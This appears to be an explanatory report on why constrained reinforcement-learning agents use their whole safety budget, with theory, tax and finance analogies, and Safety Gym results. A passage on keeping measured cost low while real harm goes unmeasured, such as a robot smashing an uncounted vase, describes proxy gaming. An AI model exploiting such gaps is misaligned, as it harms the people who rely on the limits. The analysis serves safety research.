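# Why constrained optimizers spend their whole safety budget, and how budgets should be set

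## Limits, budgets and the agents that work under them

A constrained optimizer is an agent that pursues a goal as far as a stated limit allows. It may be a trained computer system, a person or a firm. Engineers build such systems when they want good performance on a task but can accept only so much harm. They choose one quantity for the agent to maximize and another for it to keep within a limit, and the agent often uses everything the limit allows.

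A simple example is a small simulated robot that drives about a flat floor and scores points for reaching one goal position after another, with circular danger zones in between. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and each step inside a zone counts as one unsafe contact. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained this robot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and allowed it an average of 25 contacts per episode. By the end of training it averaged 25.52 contacts across ten separate runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs. With an allowance of 10, it made 9.06.

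The training method explains much of this. A Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward for every contact. The training program raises this penalty while the robot averages more than 25 contacts. It lowers the penalty when the average is below 25, so shortcuts through the danger zones become worth taking again. The penalty settles only when the average is close to 25, or when the penalty has fallen to zero because the robot gains nothing from further contacts.

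### Terms and the standard model

The contacts in this example are the cost, which is the measured quantity that the limit restricts. The cost limit, or safety budget, is the most cost that the designers permit. It is usually written d, and here it is 25. A limit is binding if the agent would incur more cost without it. Both of the robot's limits were binding. Raising d from 10 to 25 led to more contacts and increased the robot's score from 6.62 to 22.83, or roughly one point for each extra contact.

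A margin (or slack) is a deliberate gap between the limit set for an agent and the level it must not exceed. If a designer can tolerate at most 25 contacts, and so trains the robot to a limit of 20, the margin is 5. An audit is an inspection of what the agent actually did, rather than of its own report or its behaviour in a scheduled test. For the robot, that could mean replaying recordings of ordinary episodes.

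Researchers usually write the robot's problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's present action. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, the suite of simulated tasks from which this one descends. In their version, the problem is to find

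max over π of E[Σₜ rₜ | π], subject to E[Σₜ cₜ | π] ≤ d

The symbol π stands for a policy, the rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. The index t counts time steps, rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is the cost at that step: 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Σₜ adds these up over an episode. E[… | π] is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce, since the layout of the floor changes each time. In words: among the policies whose average total cost is at most d, find the one with the highest average total reward. (Many papers also give later steps less weight, which changes little here.)

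Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting points for each contact, because nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. With a limit, the designer states the tolerable amount directly, and the training program finds the penalty needed to meet it.

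The formula limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each one. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the policy for a simulated car with a budget of 25 had a mean cost of 20.5, but 34.7% of its episodes went over 25, and those episodes had an average cost of about 47. A designer who cares about single episodes can instead use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that cost exceeds a given level but not how far above that level it goes.

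### Why the limit is seldom zero

A limit of zero contacts creates two problems. First, as Ray and colleagues point out, an agent that learns by trial and error has to run into hazards to learn about them. Second, a very tight limit can keep the agent from doing its task. A robot that stands still in a safe place makes no contacts, but it is useless. Spoor and colleagues also trained the robot to press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. Its score fell from 5.59 with a limit of 25 to 0.47 with a limit of 10, which is close to not doing the task.

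Regulators of physical goods face the same difficulty. A limit of zero on natural defects in food, such as insect fragments, would in effect ban the food. The US Food and Drug Administration allows small amounts of these defects because, according to its *Food Defect Levels Handbook*, farmers and processors would find it "economically impractical" to keep every harmless, unavoidable defect out of their raw products.

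### Kinks, notches and bunching

A CMDP does not allow a policy to exceed its limit. People and firms more often face thresholds they can cross, but crossing changes what they pay. Economists distinguish two kinds of these thresholds.

At a kink, the penalty for going one unit further changes. Take an income tax of 10 percent up to 20,000 dollars and 20 percent above that. The first dollar over the line is taxed 20 cents instead of 10, and the tax on earlier dollars doesn't change. At a notch, crossing the threshold triggers a lump-sum loss. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of such rules in tax systems, gives the example of the Saver's Credit, a US tax credit for retirement saving. Under the thresholds it describes, a married couple with an income of 30,000 dollars received a credit of 50 percent on up to 2,000 dollars of deposits. At 30,001 dollars the rate was 20 percent, so one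 more dollar of income could cost the couple 600 dollars.

Either form gives people a reason to stop at the line, but the notch gives a much stronger one to anyone who would otherwise land just past it. When many stop there, the result is bunching, an excess of people, firms or runs at or just on the favourable side of a threshold. Bunching is useful evidence that people are responding to the threshold, because few other explanations would account for a cluster at exactly 30,000 dollars.

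A CMDP limit is like a notch where the loss from crossing is too large for any reward to offset. Below the limit, cost has no effect on how policies rank. A policy with 24 contacts ranks equal to one with 5 if they earn the same reward, and higher if it earns slightly more.

### The saturation premise

This indifference below the limit is deliberate. Ray and colleagues write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further no longer makes a system "meaningfully or usefully safer", and that the cost limit marks this point.

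Suppose that reducing cost below the limit d would not improve safety, as may be the case for a motor that runs safely at any torque up to its rating. An agent that spends the whole budget then does no harm by it, and unspent budget is lost performance. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning fully. It proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, the best permitted policy has a cost of exactly d. Its training method therefore includes a term that pushes cost up towards d whenever the agent is below it.

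Costs below the limit may still represent harm. Safety Gym contains vases, small blocks that stand for fragile objects, and breaking the twenty-fifth is as much of a loss as breaking the first. If harm rises in proportion to cost, each contact an agent avoids prevents some harm, even when the agent is already under its limit. A regulator who set the limit at 25 and expected agents to average 10 would get two and a half times the planned harm if they averaged 25 instead, even though they all complied with the limit.

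Food defects come close to this situation. The FDA says in its handbook that it is incorrect to assume a manufacturer "need only stay just below that level", and that actual averages are much lower. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Defect action levels* (2015), requires producers to reduce defects to the "lowest level currently feasible" at all times. It also forbids them to mix a lot that is over the limit with a cleaner one, whatever the defect level of the mixture. A constrained optimizer would do this blending, using the clean lots' unused allowance to offset the excess in the dirty ones. The FDA's number triggers enforcement, and producers have a separate duty to do better, so it would be a poor choice for d in a CMDP.

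There is little reason to think anyone has checked how often the premise holds for the limits researchers use. Ray and colleagues call the threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter" and set it to 25 for every constrained agent they trained, whatever the robot or task. That is 2.5% of the steps in an episode, and they don't argue that safety begins to suffer at the 26th contact. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, still counts a policy as safe when its cost per episode stays below 25. Spoor and colleagues remark that people often set the limit to an arbitrary value.

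Ray and colleagues do not hold to the premise consistently either. When two training runs both satisfy the limit and score equally well, they prefer the one with less cost over the whole of training, because "a lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened". This is sensible, but it treats contacts below the limit as worth avoiding. These issues matter little in a benchmark, where no one gets hurt and a shared limit makes algorithms easy to compare. They become a problem if someone takes the same approach with a deployed system, using a limit that nobody chose for its effect on safety.

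### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The complaint that an agent "takes advantage of" its safety limit can mean several things, with different causes and different remedies.

Spending the budget can mean using all that the limit allows. The robot with 25.52 contacts roughly fits this description, though it exceeded its limit by about half a contact. A cost near the limit is weak evidence on its own, since the cost might have been the same without the limit. A better test is to change the limit and see whether the cost changes with it, as it did when Spoor and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 25. Using the full budget is harmless if the saturation premise holds. Otherwise, the remedy is to lower the limit or reward the agent for staying below it.

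A separate problem is that some agents exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues trained the same robot under the same limit of 25, but with a different rule for adjusting the penalty for each contact, and it averaged 30.84. In Safety Gym, the Constrained Policy Optimization algorithm exceeded the limit on almost every task. In these cases, training failed to solve the problem the designers set. Better algorithms and a safety margin both help. Because single runs vary so much, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train to stricter limits than they need.

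Another complaint is that the agent keeps the measured cost within the limit while the real harm is higher. In the standard version of the simple driving task, hitting the vase on the floor adds nothing to the measured cost, so a robot could smash it in every episode and still record a cost of zero. Slemrod describes a human counterpart in Jerusalem. In 2010, one district taxed apartments larger than 120 square metres at a higher rate on their entire floor area. Anecdotally, some people bought two adjacent apartments, each below 120 square metres, and knocked down the wall between them. The combined home was above the threshold but was still measured as two apartments below it.

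A margin doesn't help with this kind of gap. Tightening the robot's limit from 25 to 10 doesn't protect the vase, and may put it at greater risk if the detours around the danger zones lead past it. What helps is measuring something closer to the harm, or having someone check directly.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Mathematics can show whether using the full budget is the best policy under given assumptions. Experiments can show how close robots of this sort, and language-model agents that work under a limit, come to using the full budget. Tax records and studies of regulated firms do the same for people and organizations, and they include exceptions, such as taxpayers who ignore a threshold and firms that stay well below their limit. Records of measured harm don't include harm that nobody measured, so evidence of unmeasured harm has to come largely from audits.

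## Theory: when the best policy lies exactly on the limit

Suppose a robot has two ways of doing its task. A careful policy earns an average reward of 10 per episode at an average cost of 5. A fast policy earns 30 at a cost of 45. If the designers set the cost limit d at 25, the fast policy breaks the limit and the careful one leaves 20 units unused.

The robot can do better by mixing the two. If it drives fast in a share p of its episodes and carefully in the rest, its average cost is 5 + 40p and its average reward is 10 + 20p. The limit allows any p up to 0.5, and reward rises with p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.5. The average reward is then 20, and the average cost is 25, exactly the limit.

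The same reasoning works with other numbers. Suppose a policy has a cost below d, and some other policy, permitted or not, earns more reward. The robot could switch to that other policy in a small share of its episodes. If the share is small enough, the average cost stays within d while the average reward goes up, so the original policy was not the best one permitted. The best policy therefore leaves budget unspent only when no other policy, even one over the limit, would earn more.

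### The shadow price

Optimization theory reaches the same result by a route that also puts a price on the budget. Write R(π) for the average reward of a policy π and C(π) for its average cost, and define

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ(d − C(π)), with λ ≥ 0

This is the Lagrangian. It subtracts the multiplier λ from the agent's objective for each unit of cost above d and adds λ for each unit below d. The argument has four steps.

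1. A permitted policy has d − C(π) ≥ 0, so its L is at least as large as its R. Whatever the price, the highest value of L is therefore no lower than the highest permitted reward.
2. At one particular price, λ*, the two are equal. Theorists call this strong duality.
3. Let π* be a best permitted policy. By step 2, R(π*) equals the highest value of L at the price λ*, which is at least L(π*, λ*) = R(π*) + λ*(d − C(π*)).
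4. Subtracting R(π*) from both sides leaves λ*(d − C(π*)) ≤ 0. Neither factor can be negative, so their product is zero. Either λ* = 0 or C(π*) = d.

The conclusion of step 4 is called complementary slackness. If the price is zero, the limit doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the price is positive, every best policy uses the whole budget. With several limits, the result holds for each one separately, as *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states. A robot might therefore use up its allowed contacts but not its allowed energy.

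Step 2 is the main step, and a plot explains it. Each policy is a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives all the points on the straight line between them, so the upper edge of the plot, the return-cost frontier, never dips below a straight line between two of its points. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line can therefore touch the frontier at d without passing below it anywhere, and λ* is the slope of that line. This is why λ* is also the shadow price, the extra reward from raising the limit by one unit. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that some policy must stay strictly below the limit.

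In the robot's case, the frontier between the two policies rises by 20 units of reward over 40 units of cost, so the shadow price is 0.5. A limit of 26 would allow a reward of 20.5. At this price the two policies are equally attractive, since 10 − 0.5 × 5 and 30 − 0.5 × 45 both equal 7.5.

With d = 60, the robot drives fast all the time and earns 30 at a cost of 45. It leaves 15 units unspent and would gain nothing from a higher limit, so the price is zero. For every limit from 5 to 45, the best policy spends the whole budget, and no policy can meet a limit below 5.

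### Why the best policy may need to randomize

Without a limit, an agent never needs to randomize, because some policy that takes one fixed action in each situation is always among the best (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023, *ReLOAD*). With a limit, often no fixed policy has a cost of exactly d, so the agent has to mix policies to use the whole limit. If the robot had to choose one of its two policies and stick to it, a limit of 25 would leave it with the careful one and half the reward.

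*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that the best policy for a problem with a single limit is either one fixed policy or a mixture of two. With N limits, a mixture of N + 1 policies is enough, according to *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012).

A designer can't get the same result by giving the robot a fixed penalty of 0.5 per contact. At that penalty its two policies score equally, at 0.49 it always drives fast, and at 0.51 it always drives carefully. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that the right fixed penalty solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". Adjusting the penalty during training can also push the agent back and forth. When the team trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit, single runs swung between walking normally and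 lying on the ground, although the average over many runs looked steady.

For many training methods, researchers have proved only that the mixture of all the policies produced during training meets the limit. An operator uses such a mixture by drawing one policy at random, and *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that this policy may break the limit badly. If an operator drew a policy once for each robot in a fleet, half the robots would have a cost of 45 in every episode.

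### Good episodes pay for bad ones

If each of the robot's policies makes the same number of contacts in every episode, the best mixture under an average limit of 25 has 45 contacts in half its episodes and 5 in the other half. No episode has close to 25, even though someone who sets that limit may expect about 25 in each. An average limit permits this because episodes below the limit offset those above it. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to average limits because a policy can meet one by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

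Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, take this to an extreme. A person wants to be broke at most 30 percent of the time, averaged over all possible futures. They probably won't win the lottery, and if they don't, they can live sensibly and be broke 20 percent of the time. That leaves 10 percentage points unused in nearly every possible future, and the person can use all of them in the rare future where they win. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the best permitted plan is to squander the prize.

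The reverse can also happen, in an example that Chong and colleagues take from the operations researcher Moshe Haviv. An agent has an equal chance of entering either of two branches, and may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states on average. In the first branch it has no choices and spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. In the second it can earn 20 per step with 10 percent of its time in bad states, or settle for 10 per step. Taking the better option would bring the average to 15 percent, so the agent has to decline it. This holds even after the agent has entered the second branch, where 10 percent would be within the limit, because the first branch still counts toward the average and uses up most of the budget.

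Requiring every possible path to meet the limit would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy could meet that requirement in Haviv's example, because the agent has a 50 percent chance of spending 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should apply only to what the decision-maker can control.

### Bunching at a kink

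Any agent that would otherwise go past a hard limit d stops there, but only some people stop at a kink. In the earlier example, income is taxed at 10 percent up to 20,000 dollars and 20 percent above that. We assume that people differ smoothly in how much effort it takes them to earn more.

Moore (2022), in *Evaluating Tax Reforms without Elasticities*, derives the bunching by comparing what each person would earn under two simpler taxes, a flat 10 percent and a flat 20 percent. People who would earn less than 20,000 at 10 percent stay below the kink, and people who would earn more than 20,000 even at 20 percent go past it. Those who would earn more than 20,000 at 10 percent but less at 20 percent stop at exactly 20,000, because they keep 90 cents of the last dollar before the kink but only 80 cents of the next, and they need an amount between the two to make earning another dollar worth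 the effort.

The size of this last group depends on how strongly people respond to tax. Economists measure this response by an elasticity, e, the percentage by which earnings rise when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. In the standard model, people stop at the kink if they would have earned between 20,000 and 20,000 × (0.9/0.8)ᵉ dollars under a flat 10 percent tax. The upper end is about 20,600 dollars with an illustrative elasticity of 0.25, and nobody bunches at the kink if the elasticity is zero.

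### The empty range above a notch

Now suppose the tax is 10 percent of all income for people who earn up to 20,000 dollars, and 12 percent of all income for people who earn more. Someone earning 20,000 keeps 18,000, but someone earning 20,100 keeps only 17,688. Take-home pay doesn't get back to 18,000 until earnings reach about 20,455. Anyone earning between 20,000 and 20,455 could have more money and more free time by earning 20,000 instead, so nobody should choose an income in that range, whatever their tastes.

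Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, call this the region of strictly dominated choice. When the tax rate on all income jumps from t to t + Δt at an income Y*, its width is

Δt × Y* / (1 − t − Δt)

which here is 400/0.88, or about 455 dollars. People who would otherwise have landed in this range have reason to bunch even if their elasticity is zero, which is never the case at a kink.

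Most people respond at least a little, so the bunching extends further. The last person to bunch finds 20,000 dollars exactly as good as the best available income above the line. With the same elasticity of 0.25, Kleven and Waseem's formula implies that this person would have earned about 22,500 dollars without the notch. Everyone who would have earned between 20,000 and about 22,500 dollars moves down to the line, so nobody earns between 20,000 and about 22,400. In this example, a two-point rise in the rate on all income moves people about four times as far as a ten-point rise on additional income.

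Elasticities vary in a real population, and people with low elasticities partly fill the upper end of this gap. The dominated range should still be empty. If tax records show people in it, something other than their preferences over money and leisure is keeping them there.

### What other kinds of limit allow

The limit in a standard CMDP applies to average cost. Other forms of the limit restrict different quantities, and an agent that maximizes reward will behave differently under each. To compare them, we can give the robot a third, reckless policy that earns 60 at a cost of 500, again assuming that each policy's cost is the same in every episode.

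| Limit | Best permitted mixture | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 50% fast, 50% careful | 20 | 25 |
| Cost above 25 in at most 10% of episodes | 10% reckless, 90% careful | 15 | 54.5 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | 5% fast, 95% careful | 11 | 7 |
| Cost at most 25 in every episode | 100% careful | 10 | 5 |

The second row, a chance constraint, produces more than twice the average cost of the first row, although it sounds stricter. Once an episode exceeds 25, a cost of 500 counts the same as a cost of 45, so the robot uses the highest-reward policy in the full 10 percent of episodes that are allowed to exceed the limit. An average limit counts every unit of cost, and at a limit of 25 the reckless policy earns too little extra reward to justify its cost.

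A low enough limit on average cost can guarantee a low probability of any unsafe event. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one such step in an episode can't exceed the average number per episode, so a limit of 0.01 keeps at least 99 percent of episodes free of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limiting the average is still not equivalent to limiting the probability. An agent with 50 unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred meets the 99 percent requirement, but its average cost is 0.5, well above the 0.01 limit.

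The third row limits conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) defines as the average over the worst fraction of episodes. CVaR reflects both how often bad episodes happen and how bad they are. The robot still uses its full allowance, since its worst 10 percent of episodes average exactly 25, but this allowance permits far less harm overall.

The last row is an almost-sure limit, which *Saute RL* (2022) describes as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. It suits cases where a surplus on one occasion cannot make up for a shortage on another. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out.

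The complementary slackness result derived above does not apply to this case. Under this limit, the robot earns half the reward it could have earned under an average limit of 25, yet it stays 20 units below the limit. Mixing no longer helps, because any episode of fast driving breaks the rule. Raising the limit to 26 would change nothing. A robot with finer control could drive fast until its running total approached 25 and then slow down, closing most of the gap.

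Designers can also limit the cost of each step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links this kind of limit to planetary exploration and healthcare, where an agent must be safe at every moment, even while learning. The agent can't carry unused allowance over from one step to another, but it may use the full allowance at each of 1,000 steps because nothing else limits the total.

### Larger losses under a limit on risk

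Banks have for decades used a form of chance constraint based on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability over a given period. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) examines how an investor behaves when VaR is limited. Suppose the investor starts with 100 dollars and wants to get the most satisfaction from their final wealth, but must have at least 90 dollars at the end of the year with a probability of 99 percent.

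In the model, the investor can insure separately against each possible state of the market. Insurance against the worst states is the most expensive. The limit restricts only how often final wealth falls below 90 dollars, so the investor buys enough insurance to finish with exactly 90 in moderately bad states and leaves the worst 1 percent uninsured. The uninsured states are the same whatever the investor's wealth or attitude to risk.

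The investor pays for the insurance with wealth from the states it does not cover, which include the worst ones. In a very bad year, the investor therefore ends up poorer than an otherwise identical investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro prove, for a standard family of preferences, that expected losses in these states are at least as large as without the limit.

The increase was modest in the cases they computed, with losses 1 to 10 percent larger than the unrestricted investor's. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under VaR as under a limit on the expected size of losses. The model assumes that investors know all the probabilities and can insure against anything, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. But the incentive exists under much weaker assumptions, wherever an agent can shift harm into outcomes that already count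 as failures.

This result has the same structure as the tax notch. In Basak and Shapiro's proof, the VaR limit acts as a fixed bonus for finishing at or above the floor. Outcomes pile up at exactly 90 dollars, with an empty range just below, because an investor who will miss the floor has no reason to miss it narrowly. A limit on expected losses works more like a kink, with a penalty for every dollar below the floor. Outcomes still pile up at 90, but without a gap below, and the worst losses are smaller than with no limit.

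Connections between institutions can make the problem worse. Bourlès, Deroïan and colleagues (2025) model financial institutions that own shares in one another, each keeping its probability of default at a target. Closer links lead them to take more risk, and expected shortfall grows, exposing their creditors to larger losses.

### When an agent stops short

An agent may stay below a limit because it has no use for the rest of the budget, like the robot with a limit of 60. Similarly, the VaR limit doesn't change the behavior of an investor who would finish above 90 dollars often enough without it.

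An agent may dislike the cost itself, but this changes its behaviour only if the dislike outweighs the original shadow price, which is 0.5 for the robot. Suppose the robot's reward already includes a deduction of 0.3 for each contact. The careful policy is then worth 8.5 and the fast one 16.5, so the robot still spends its entire budget of 25, and only the shadow price changes, falling to 0.2. With a deduction of 0.6, the careful policy is worth 7 and the fast one 3, so the robot stays at a cost of 5 whatever the limit. Similarly, in Basak and Shapiro's calculations, the limit on expected losses fails to bind in a few cases, all for the most risk-averse investor they consider.

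Uncertainty about the outcome can also keep an agent below the limit if exceeding it brings a large penalty. Suppose a factory earns 1 for each unit of pollution it plans to emit and can plan for at most 110 units. Its actual emissions are equally likely to fall anywhere from 10 units below the plan to 10 above it, and it pays a fine if they exceed 100. Each unit planned beyond 90 adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a fine, so the factory does best to plan for 90 if the fine is more than 20, and for the full 110 if it is less. A limit on average emissions creates no such reason for caution, because emissions above and below the plan cancel out.

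Changing behaviour takes effort, and the gain may be too small to justify it. In the same model as before, a person who would earn 20,300 dollars under a flat 10 percent tax gains about 22 dollars by moving down to the threshold if it is a kink, but about 400 if it is a notch. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* measures this inertia by the loss people will tolerate rather than adjust. Inertia doesn't reliably make anyone safer, because it also keeps people above a threshold when they would do better to get under it.

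People may also not know where a threshold is, or may misunderstand what happens when they cross it. The model in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) allows for taxpayers who confuse kinks with notches. Someone who wrongly believes that crossing into a higher bracket raises the tax on all their income will limit their income more than the real schedule warrants. Hiding the limit from a trained robot may not have the same effect, since the training program applies it either way.

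## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning agents

In a Lagrangian method, the training program applies the limit through λ, the penalty for each unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the program replaces the old penalty λₖ with a new one:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − d))

Cₖ is the average cost in the latest batch, and η is a step size. Spoor and colleagues used a starting penalty of 1 and a step size of 0.035. With those values and a limit of 25, an average of 45 contacts would raise the penalty to 1.7, and an average of 5 would lower it to 0.3.

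Reward doesn't appear in this formula, so the program lowers the penalty whether or not more contacts would help with the task. It also lowers the penalty faster when the agent is further below the limit, so the cut is twenty times as large at 5 contacts as at 24. The limit therefore works as a target. Because λ can't go below zero, the program can reduce the penalty for contacts but never reward the agent for making them.

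The update rule for λ bounds how far average cost can exceed the limit. Call Cₖ − d the excess, which is negative when cost is below the limit. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess, so after K updates λ has risen by at least η times the sum of all the excesses. The average excess is therefore at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK). If λ rises from 1 to 8 over 1,750 updates, for example, average cost over training is at most 0.11 above the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this bound for a team of agents. The bound holds however badly the agents do their task. But it covers only the average over training, so cost can stay above the limit for long stretches if lower cost at other times makes up for it.

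Such swings are common because λ depends on the accumulated excess. Suppose cost starts at 45 and falls slowly. The penalty keeps rising until cost is back at 25, so it is highest just when no further correction is needed. Cost then drops well below 25, and the penalty starts to fall. PID control, a standard engineering method, is meant to dampen this cycle by also basing the penalty on the current excess and how fast cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both rules as special cases of a feedback controller that regulates cost.

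If a designer adds another term to the formula, average cost may settle above or below the limit d. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a term that compares a reference level with a score from a model that judges images of the scene. The penalty then stops changing when this term and the cost term cancel out. If the weighted score stays 2 units below its reference level, average cost can stay 2 units above the limit.

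### Early results from Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues showed in 2019 that the rule could hold neural-network agents close to a limit. They trained agents on 18 tasks with a limit of 25, three runs per task, and compared them with agents trained without one. Adding the rule to PPO, a common training algorithm, removed about 97% of the excess above the limit, but it also cut the average score to 24% of PPO's score without a limit.

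We can learn little from these results about unspent budget. The researchers' measure of violation counts any cost below 25 as zero. They also used the same limit throughout, so they could not test whether cost would rise or fall with it.

### The same agents under two limits

Spoor and colleagues did change the limit, using eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four of them, a small robot drives in a circle, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated body (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) runs forward as fast as it can, and each time step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost.

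For each task they chose two limits and trained agents with the ordinary rule above, a PID rule, and a fixed penalty meant to suit the limit. They also trained agents at 25 other fixed penalties, from 0.1 to 10, to trace the return-cost frontier. With eight tasks and ten runs of each setup, they did 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs, each of 35 million time steps. The table gives their results for the ordinary rule, averaged over the last 5% of training, with standard deviations.

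| Task | Limits | Cost, lower limit | Cost, higher limit | Score, lower limit | Score, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 42.4 ± 5.3 | 41.8 ± 10.3 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 6.6 ± 3.1 | 22.8 ± 1.9 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 2.1 |
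| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 357.8 ± 35.0 | 1,683 ± 38 | 1,683 ± 141 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 381.7 ± 59.0 | 3,128 ± 77 | 3,400 ± 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 315.4 ± 190.7 | 2,746 ± 541 | 2,940 ± 534 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 323.5 ± 162.7 | 3,387 ± 23 | 2,727 ± 1,055 |

Cost rose with the limit in every task. In the navigation tasks, it ranged from 7.8 to 9.6 under a limit of 10 and from 19.9 to 26.7 under a limit of 25. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, average cost was between 78% and 111% of the limit.

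*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reports similar figures for the same rule under a limit of 25. Average cost was between 17.3 and 28.9 in six velocity tasks and ten navigation tasks. Some of these agents achieved very little. In one box-pushing task, the agent averaged 24.3 contacts and scored 1.3, while the paper's own method scored 15.6 with 10.4 contacts. A cost near the limit is therefore poor evidence that an agent needed the budget for its task.

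### Sixteen times the budget for a similar score

In the velocity tasks, Spoor and colleagues raised the cost limit from 25 to 400, and cost rose by a factor of 12 to 17. Hopper's score didn't change, HalfCheetah's rose by 7%, Walker2d's rose by 9%, and Ant's fell by 19%.

Walker2d gained the most, adding 272 points to a score of 3,128 with 359 more steps above the speed threshold, or about three quarters of a point per step. The Goal robot, by contrast, more than tripled its score with 16 more contacts. Under a limit of 400, the speed-limited agents would break the speed threshold more than 300 times per episode for little gain in score, even if the designer meant the limit as an outer bound to approach only when the task required it.

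This is possible because the update rule keeps lowering the penalty while cost is below 400, whatever happens to the score. Running faster earns more at each step, so training favours it once the penalty is small. The total score may still not rise, for instance if the agent falls more often at higher speed.

Cost clearly rose in every task, but the runs vary too much to show whether scores changed at all. With ten runs per setting, every cost increase is almost five standard errors or more, while the Walker2d gain and the Ant loss in score are each about two standard errors and the HalfCheetah gain is less than one. Costs also varied widely between runs of the same task. HalfCheetah's average cost of 315 has a standard deviation of 191, so some runs probably exceeded 400 while others stayed far below it.

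Better training could have produced higher scores under the larger budget. With fixed penalties chosen for the limit of 400, HalfCheetah scored 4,089 at a cost of 284, and Walker2d scored 4,334 at a cost of 410. HalfCheetah agents under the ordinary rule scored 28% less than the fixed-penalty agents while incurring more cost. These scores are noisy too, with standard deviations of 1,972 and 1,189. Still, they suggest that the frontier rises between limits of 25 and 400, so the shadow price over this range should not be assumed to be zero. They also suggest that agents under the ordinary rule used the budget without finding the best policies it allowed.

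The estimated frontier depends on the training algorithm. When Spoor and colleagues traced it for the Circle task with a different algorithm, SAC, the trade-off was less favourable. The frontier's slope also varies within a task. For Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. For Circle, it is steep up to about 20 and nearly flat beyond. The Circle agents in the table doubled their cost within the steep part but scored no better, although their scores varied widely between runs. These slopes can help a designer choose a limit.

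In other experiments too, a bigger budget didn't reliably improve performance. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained four simulated hands to play a piece on the piano under four limits on actuator power, from 4.32 to 144. With the algorithm CPO, the hands played more accurately under the two looser limits than under the two stricter ones, but with CUP they played least accurately under the loosest limit. With only three runs per limit, the order could be partly due to chance.

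### Agents that miss the limit

A fixed penalty does not steer an agent's cost towards the limit. In the Circle task, where the limit was 25, Spoor and colleagues found that agents trained with a fixed penalty averaged only 4.75 contacts. They scored 45.2, more than the agents trained under the ordinary rule, which made 19.9 contacts. In the velocity tasks, the fixed-penalty agents had costs of 0.5 to 6.3, also far below the limit of 25.

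With this restraint, agents scored slightly more on HalfCheetah than under the ordinary rule, but 15% less on Walker2d and 23% less on Hopper. On Ant, they averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run must have failed badly.

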